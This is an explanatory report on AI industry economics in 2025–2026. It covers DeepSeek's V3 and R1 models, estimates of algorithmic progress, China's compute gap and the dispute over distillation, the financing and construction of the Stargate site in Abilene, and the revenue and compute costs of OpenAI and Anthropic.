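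DeepSeek's achievement with V3 was to make several known or half-tested ideas work together in a very large model, and then to publish the details. Google had used one of these ideas, the mixture of experts, for translation in 2020, and the French startup Mistral had used it in a language model by January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore concludes that V3's design was not a complete surprise.

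### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. OpenAI had not explained how it made o1.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without the usual stage of showing a model examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. A program rewarded the model only for correct answers in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

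R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. It later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. DeepSeek also used R1 to train several smaller models from other developers, which became better at reasoning than the original versions.

On January 27, 2025, a month after the cost figure that alarmed investors became public, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors feared that other labs would buy far fewer chips if DeepSeek could make a model this good with 2,048.

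### How fast the compute requirement falls

V3 took little compute to train partly because it came late. Every year, researchers find ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, a trend called algorithmic progress. A lab that trains a model of GPT-4's quality two years after GPT-4 should expect to need much less compute than OpenAI did, even if the lab is not unusually efficient.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early estimate. It used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as 4.5 to 14.3 months. It also cites a later estimate, inferred from the falling price of running open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download)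 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Others have proposed faster rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher 2025 estimate. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

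| Estimate | Compute for a fixed ability falls each year by a factor of | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Prices of open-weight models | 3.2 | 2.0 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.7 years |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

These estimates measure different things. MIRI's covers only the models that used the least compute to reach an existing level of ability, and it depends on subjective weights for the different levels. Such models may have learned from the answers of stronger ones, a shortcut that a lab at the frontier can't take. The rate of 60 is therefore more relevant to a lab that is catching up than to one in the lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

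### Savings that depend on size

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the savings had come from. They trained small models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed recent inventions to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most inventions saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements, the total was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho's team had found.

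Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for loss but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to a typical 2023 training run and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data account for 88% of that gain.

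The 3,360 figure is uncertain because it extrapolates a trend in tiny models to runs of about 10^22 FLOP. The study also stops in 2023, so it covers neither reasoning models nor most of DeepSeek's work. But if the pattern holds, "larger players gain more from algorithms", as the researchers put it. A small lab can also miss a good idea, because the idea may look useless until someone tries it on a big cluster.

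### Did labs still need big clusters?

The investors who sold Nvidia assumed that labs wanted a model of fixed ability and would stop buying chips once they had it. But a lab can use the same savings to get a better model from the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes researchers' usual way of combining the two:

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain**

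More efficient training methods benefit a lab more if it has more chips. At V3's utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat V3's entire pretraining in just over a day. DeepSeek had published its methods, so any owner of such a cluster could adopt them and train for three months instead.

The labs chose to keep increasing their compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much training needs. The training runs are better evidence. OpenAI used nearly 300 times as much compute on GPT-6 Astra as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

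Spending on this scale shows what the labs believed, and they could all have been wrong. But as far as outsiders can tell, no lab has since taken the lead with a cluster as small as V3's, and Chinese companies have been building larger clusters too. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that even DeepSeek is planning a massive data center in Inner Mongolia.

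The investors were wrong about demand for chips, but DeepSeek had exposed a weakness in the scaling strategy. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to reach a new level of ability has to earn the money back before someone else reaches the same level cheaply.

### How long a lead lasts

DeepSeek's R1 was released only 130 days after the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka calculated this gap for each open-weight model using an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over several years.

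On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Labs can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and widened afterwards. Any count of days between releases also leaves out models that the leading labs have finished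 but not released.

Still, customers will find little difference between the models on sale for many tasks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its main index and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, while Kimi cost half as much.

### China's shortage of chips

Chinese labs have stayed this close with much less hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites, owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably there.

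Their estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, and less than xAI had at its first site in September 2024. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Huawei also built slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, nearly three years before the site reached 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion and expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with about 1.2 for an actual H100 by Epoch AI's usual multiplier.

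China has plenty of buildings and electricity but lacks advanced chips and the fast memory attached to them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

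Even so, Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3. Chinese labs are short of compute only when compared with American labs.

### The dispute over distillation

Another explanation for the narrow gap, given by American officials, is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A lab can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard problem and use it to train its own models repeatedly.

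For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), published on AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice of using US models to train Chinese ones had spread from universities to industry. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers later used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

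Distillation isn't illegal, and labs worldwide use it. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

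Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed. They told Reuters that distillation explained only part of the progress, because Chinese labs had also improved their own algorithms, model designs, training data and engineering. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

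Both sides stand to gain from their own answer, and neither has published a measurement. Distillation probably can't replace pretraining, because it supplies too little text. Even if each of the 10,750 examples ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total only about 100 million tokens. A company that collected a thousand times as many would still have less than 1% of the text that DeepSeek used for V3. R1-Zero also learned reasoning by trial and error, without examples from a teacher.

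However, a small amount of good data can make a large difference in later training, as DeepSeek's small models showed. Labs now also use later training to teach the coding and office skills that customers pay for. Distillation could therefore explain much of how quickly Chinese labs match a new American model at particular tasks, but little of how they trained the underlying model so cheaply.

Prominent American developers now borrow from Chinese labs too, building products on their open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But a lab that depends on distillation has to wait for the teacher model to improve. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the American official is right, the lag should grow once US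 labs find a way to block distillation.

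## Stargate in Abilene and the financing of large sites

OpenAI announced a plan to use far more of Nvidia's chips six days before DeepSeek's success reduced Nvidia's market value by $590 billion. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. That was 135 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and they promised to start spending $100 billion immediately.

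The Stargate company started slowly. Later in 2025, Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* said the company had reportedly not signed any contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Workers had begun clearing land at their site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, well before the Stargate announcement. The name "Stargate" now refers to several projects with different owners and lenders.

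### How OpenAI got a gigawatt

OpenAI owns neither the buildings in Abilene nor the chips. It had relied on Microsoft for computing power but was unhappy with how much it could get, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

Crusoe, a data center developer, built the site and formed a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for it. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) puts the 206-megawatt first phase at $3.4 billion. Another $11.6 billion followed for the rest. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase and led the lenders that provided $7.1 billion for the second, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

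Oracle leases the site for 15 years, buys and runs the Nvidia chips, and sells the computing power to OpenAI. This lets OpenAI use a larger company's credit. A bank might hesitate to lend billions against a loss-making startup's promises, but Oracle had agreed to pay the rent before the buildings were finished.

| Party | Role in Abilene | Loss if OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents the computing power | Access to the chips |
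| Oracle | Leases the site and owns the chips | OpenAI's payments, while it still owes rent |
| Nvidia | Sells the chips | Future sales |
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary | Own the buildings | Little, unless Oracle also stops paying |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | Lent $9.4 billion | Little, unless the rent stops and the buildings lose over a third of their value |

(The last row assumes that the $15 billion raised for the site includes the loans.)

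Oracle therefore takes the first loss, and its exposure extends beyond Abilene. The investor Tunguz lists an OpenAI commitment to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, or $300 billion in all.

Oracle could look for another tenant if OpenAI stopped paying. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI once planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Finding a replacement was easy while every large developer wanted more compute, but a slump severe enough to stop OpenAI from paying would probably hurt the other possible tenants too.

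In Ohio, Nvidia carries much more of the risk. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a 20-year lease that OpenAI signed in August 2026. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI leaves and SB Energy can't find another tenant and has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion. Nvidia would owe this money just as demand for its chips was falling, when it would be least able to pay.

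### Eight buildings in 29 months

Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs their progress from satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements:

| Date | Buildings in operation | Computing power (H100e) | IT power | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
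| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

In one image, neatly parked cars around Building 1 suggested that its construction was finished, while trucks and equipment around Building 2 showed that it was still being built.

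Such estimates can still be off by months. Epoch AI first counted four buildings as operational in early April 2026. Oracle then implied in a post that only two were running on April 22, and Epoch AI moved its date for the four buildings to late May.

The September figure is firmer because Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would be completed on November 1. It based this on Building 8 looking in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and it thought Building 3 had taken another seven months from that point. By the revised timeline, Building 3 took eight months, so Building 8 would be completed in late November.

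Epoch AI ranks Abilene second in computing power among known AI data centers, behind Colossus 2. It ranks third by IT power, behind Colossus 2 and an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

The first building at Abilene took 16 months from the start of land clearing. Musk claimed that the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, which had about four-fifths as much computing power, took 122 days, but xAI started with an existing factory. Abilene was fast for a new site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says that vertical construction began in September 2024 and that the first two buildings were finished faster than any others Cleanview had measured.

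With cooling and other overheads, the site needs about 1.2 gigawatts. Some of that comes from the grid, which carries local wind power, and some from on-site gas turbines. Lockwood describes an application for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant, enough for about 30% of the site's needs.

Six more American sites are under construction. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that, together with Abilene, they would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. At least three will have their own gas plants, which lets the developers avoid the long wait for a grid connection but probably makes the sites more expensive. Local politics may slow construction. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans to put one of the smaller data centers, has banned any future data centers.

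### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The joint venture's $15 billion for the site is $18 billion per gigawatt, which leaves $20 billion per gigawatt for the chips, servers and network.

The cost of power is harder to separate out. For the Ohio campus, SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines, which together would support at least 10 gigawatts. One gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.4 gigawatts of supply, which would cost around $5 billion at the Ohio price.

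| Part of the site | Approximate cost per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $20 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $13 billion |
| Power plant and transmission lines | $5 billion |
| Total | $38 billion |

Abilene uses the grid as well as its own turbines, so it probably spent less on power and more on buildings than this. The figure for chips also looks low, at about $40,000 for each Blackwell, including its share of the servers and network. An H100 alone cost $34,000 in 2022. OpenAI's own estimate is higher, about $50 billion per gigawatt, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*. The prices of buildings and power plants change little between chip generations, so expensive equipment probably explains most of the gap.

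### OpenAI's changing commitments

OpenAI and its executives have given several totals for what the company will spend:

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Stargate's planned investment over four years |
| October 2025 | About $1 trillion | Contracts for more than 20 gigawatts over the next decade |
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Altman's total for infrastructure commitments |
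| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Projected compute spending through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Projected compute spending through 2030 |

Some of the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may come from counting fewer years rather than from plans to spend less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* says OpenAI gave investors the lower number only months after Altman gave the higher one. Quartz (2026) attributes the later rise to $750 billion to new deals with cloud companies. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $150 billion a year.

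The spending has caused tension between Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, ahead of a planned public offering, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop (2026).

### OpenAI's accounts

The writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives these figures:

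| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The eightfold increase in Zitron's headline refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion. Most of the increase came from a $41.6 billion accounting charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to OpenAI shares. Other adjustments partly offset this charge, which was not money spent on running the business. The operating loss is a better guide, and it rose 2.4-fold while revenue rose 3.5-fold.

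OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes the computing power used to serve customers, was 57% of revenue, so the company made a profit before counting research, marketing and administration. Research alone cost more than its total revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion during the year, including $10.6 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks mostly means training models.

OpenAI's revenue jumped nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is more than three-quarters of its revenue for all of 2025. But *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability".

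By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year. That was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), so the target was presumably about $62 billion. At the November rate, a year's revenue would not cover the $60 billion OpenAI has promised Oracle for 2027.

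### The cloud companies' own money

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have large profits from older businesses, so they depend less on arrangements like the one in Abilene. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings) of about $200 billion for the year. Google's parent, Alphabet, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta expected $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon's budget was about six times the cost of Abilene, though it also covers warehouses.

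The next sites from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are larger than Abilene. Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,925 for Amazon's in Indiana and 1,632 for Meta's Hyperion, all in 2028. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, Fairwater would cost $86 billion and Hyperion $62 billion. If one of these companies has overestimated demand, its shareholders lose money, but it can probably still pay its bills. Oracle and OpenAI are less able to absorb such a loss.

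### The case that it is a bubble

The sceptics' most basic objection is that OpenAI has promised money it doesn't have. "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments," the analyst Gil Luria said in October 2025, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*.

Critics also worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Sales are a poor sign of demand if the customer can't afford the product without the seller's help. In 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* reports that some analysts call this arrangement "circular revenue". The chipmaker AMD made a deal that gives OpenAI AMD shares, which OpenAI could sell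 to buy more AMD chips.

Nvidia's offer amounts to $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion, so Nvidia would supply a fifth of the money and get back more than that from chip sales. This is closer to a discount that OpenAI pays for with shares than to Nvidia buying its own chips. OpenAI would still have to find the other $40 billion for each gigawatt from customers, investors or companies willing to borrow on its behalf.

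The guarantee in Ohio is more worrying than the circular payments. An investor in OpenAI can lose only what it has invested, whereas Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion on a site it doesn't own.

Debt makes the timing of revenue important because borrowers owe regular payments even if customers arrive three years late, and the chips lose value in the meantime. Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over its expected life. If $22 billion of chips last six years, the annual expense is $3.7 billion. If they last three, it is $7.3 billion. A company that assumes six years when the chips are worth running for only three overstates its profits.

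A chip can also become uneconomic while it still works. Abilene needs about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, while an actual H100 needs about 1.2. The owner of a site that can't get more electricity might replace working H100s to get about 50% more computing power from the same supply. Oracle's 15-year lease on Abilene will probably outlast two or three generations of chips, so more spending would follow the initial $31.2 billion.

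These concerns have already moved markets. In October 2026, confusion over a $20 billion gap in OpenAI's reported revenue rate unsettled AI investors (Euronews, *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?*, 2026).

### The case that demand is real

OpenAI's revenue growth is the best answer to doubts about the financing. Its annualized revenue in November 2026 was 13 times its 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. Even the target it missed would have been an extraordinary result for almost any other business. Fortune reported that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June.

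Little of OpenAI's revenue seems to come from its own backers. SoftBank and Microsoft paid it $1.17 billion in 2025, according to Zitron. Even if all of that was revenue, it was only 9% of the year's total. The circular deals help finance the data centers, but outside customers provide most of OpenAI's income.

Older chips have also kept some of their value. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 in 2026, four years after Nvidia released the H100. The lease gives some support to the assumption that chips have a five-year life, but it happened during a shortage. Old chips would be harder to rent out if the supply of new ones caught up with demand.

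Luria's objection still partly holds despite OpenAI's revenue growth, because the company's commitments have grown too. OpenAI has to keep increasing its revenue for years while charging prices that cover the cost of the chips.

### What a $40 billion site must earn

Suppose a company spends $40 billion on a site with roughly a gigawatt of IT power. Following the Abilene breakdown, $22 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment that lasts five years, and $18 billion on buildings and power that last 15. Investors and lenders want a return of 8% a year. As with a mortgage, equal annual payments can cover both the original cost and the return:

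**annual payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the rate of return and n is the life in years. The annual costs are then:

- $5.5 billion for the computing equipment
- $2.1 billion for the buildings and power supply
- $0.5 billion for electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour and 70% of full load
- $0.4 billion for staff, repairs and insurance, assumed to be 1% of the site's cost

The total is $8.5 billion a year. At Abilene's cost per chip, the site would have about 510,000 Blackwells, so the owner would need to earn roughly $1.90 per chip-hour. The estimate of GPT-4.5's training cost used a typical rent of $2 for an H100, which is only 40% as fast as a Blackwell. The owner could therefore make a good profit at those prices, but it also has to cover its costs for several years as newer chips push rents down.

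The lab that rents the site needs to earn more than $8.5 billion, because it also has to pay for staff, marketing and everything else. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were about half its total costs in 2025. If the same proportion holds, a lab needs about $17 billion in annual revenue to break even on the site. The result depends heavily on how long the chips last:

| Life of the chips | Owner's annual costs | Rent needed per chip-hour | Lab's break-even revenue |
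|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.5 billion | $2.60 | $23 billion |
| 5 years | $8.5 billion | $1.90 | $17 billion |
| 7 years | $7.2 billion | $1.60 | $14 billion |

If such sites last five years, OpenAI's revenue in late November would support about three of them. The seven American Stargate sites have a total power of 9 gigawatts, equivalent to about six such sites, so OpenAI would need around $100 billion a year by 2029, twice its November rate. That seems achievable given its growth in 2025 and 2026.

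The Ohio campus would add the equivalent of about seven more by 2032, bringing the requirement to roughly $220 billion a year, not counting OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and others. To reach that, OpenAI has to keep winning customers while keeping its prices up, even though cheaper open-weight models are close behind.

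## Anthropic and the sale of automated work

The labs hope to get most of this revenue from employers, who would pay for AI with money they now spend on wages. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in selling such work. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public that November, so outsiders can check whether the business pays for its compute.

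### Why labs want to sell labour

Companies spend far less on software than on the people who use it. The research firm Gartner put worldwide software spending at about $1.2 trillion in 2025, while American employers alone pay about $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits. An AI lab competes for wages rather than software budgets when its model finishes office workers' tasks instead of merely helping with them.

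Anthropic's most expensive individual plan for Claude, its family of models, costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That is 1.6% of the cost of employing a programmer at $150,000 a year. If Claude could do half of that programmer's job, the employer would still gain even if the plan cost many times as much.

Sums like these can make even very large training runs look cheap. The final run for GPT-6 Astra probably cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. If AI did 1% of the work that American employers pay for, it would replace $150 billion a year in wages. If the labs charged a fifth of that, they would earn $30 billion a year, enough for more than twenty such runs, though they would also have to pay for inference and research.

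Investors have adopted the argument. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, who said the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output". SpaceX estimated its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* reported a larger figure for Anthropic before the company published its prospectus for potential shareholders.

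Such figures are a poor guide to what a company will earn. Before its own share sale in 2019, Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion by counting journeys that people made in their own cars. Its revenue in 2024 was $44 billion, less than 1% of that. Anthropic's $30 trillion likewise includes work that its models can't yet do, and work that customers might give to a cheaper model.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

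Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) points out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year.

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and for years it cost more than the company earned. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023, more than ten times that year's revenue. Parekh calculates in *AI* that the company was still spending $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

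| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.48 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

(The compute figures for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting other quarters from longer totals.)

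The last row worried investors. At that rate, compute would cost close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its amended prospectus of November 2, the company explained that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

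Short-term deals therefore accounted for about half of the quarter's compute spending. If long contracts would have provided the same compute for a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. Without the donation charge as well, the profit would have been $3.1 billion. Anthropic made the loss while serving more customers than it had planned for.

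The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it was an accounting charge like OpenAI's in 2025. The charge came from changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares, and of similar instruments. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

### Training or serving customers?

Anthropic reports training and inference compute as a single expense. Sacra, a company research firm, warns in its profile *Anthropic* that comparing this expense with revenue therefore does not give a gross margin, the revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

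The split between training and inference matters because a lab can in principle stop training but can't serve customers without inference. If Anthropic divided its compute equally between the two, as Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI did in 2025, inference would have cost $4.9 billion in the third quarter, or 29% of revenue. If inference took three-quarters of the compute, it would have cost $7.4 billion, or 44% of revenue. In either case, Anthropic would have earned much more from its existing models than it spent running them.

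Anthropic can't stop training new models for long, because customers switch when another lab releases a better one. Much of its revenue therefore depends on models it has yet to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A forecast of Anthropic's profits has to include the cost of training as well as inference.

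Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, also complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each, so investors can't tell how badly a dispute with one of them would hurt Anthropic. All three have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power and sell Claude to their own customers through their cloud marketplaces, which bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

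### New Carlisle and the Google contract

Amazon built its largest site for Anthropic on farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. The site is the center of Project Rainier, a group of data centers that use Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Amazon announced in October 2025 that nearly 500,000 of these chips were running. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so together they provided about 330,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At the time, OpenAI had only one building in operation at Abilene, with 127,000 H100e.

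Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will have 1,925 megawatts in 2028, which would cost $73 billion at Abilene's cost per megawatt. Amazon may pay less, since it designs the chips itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

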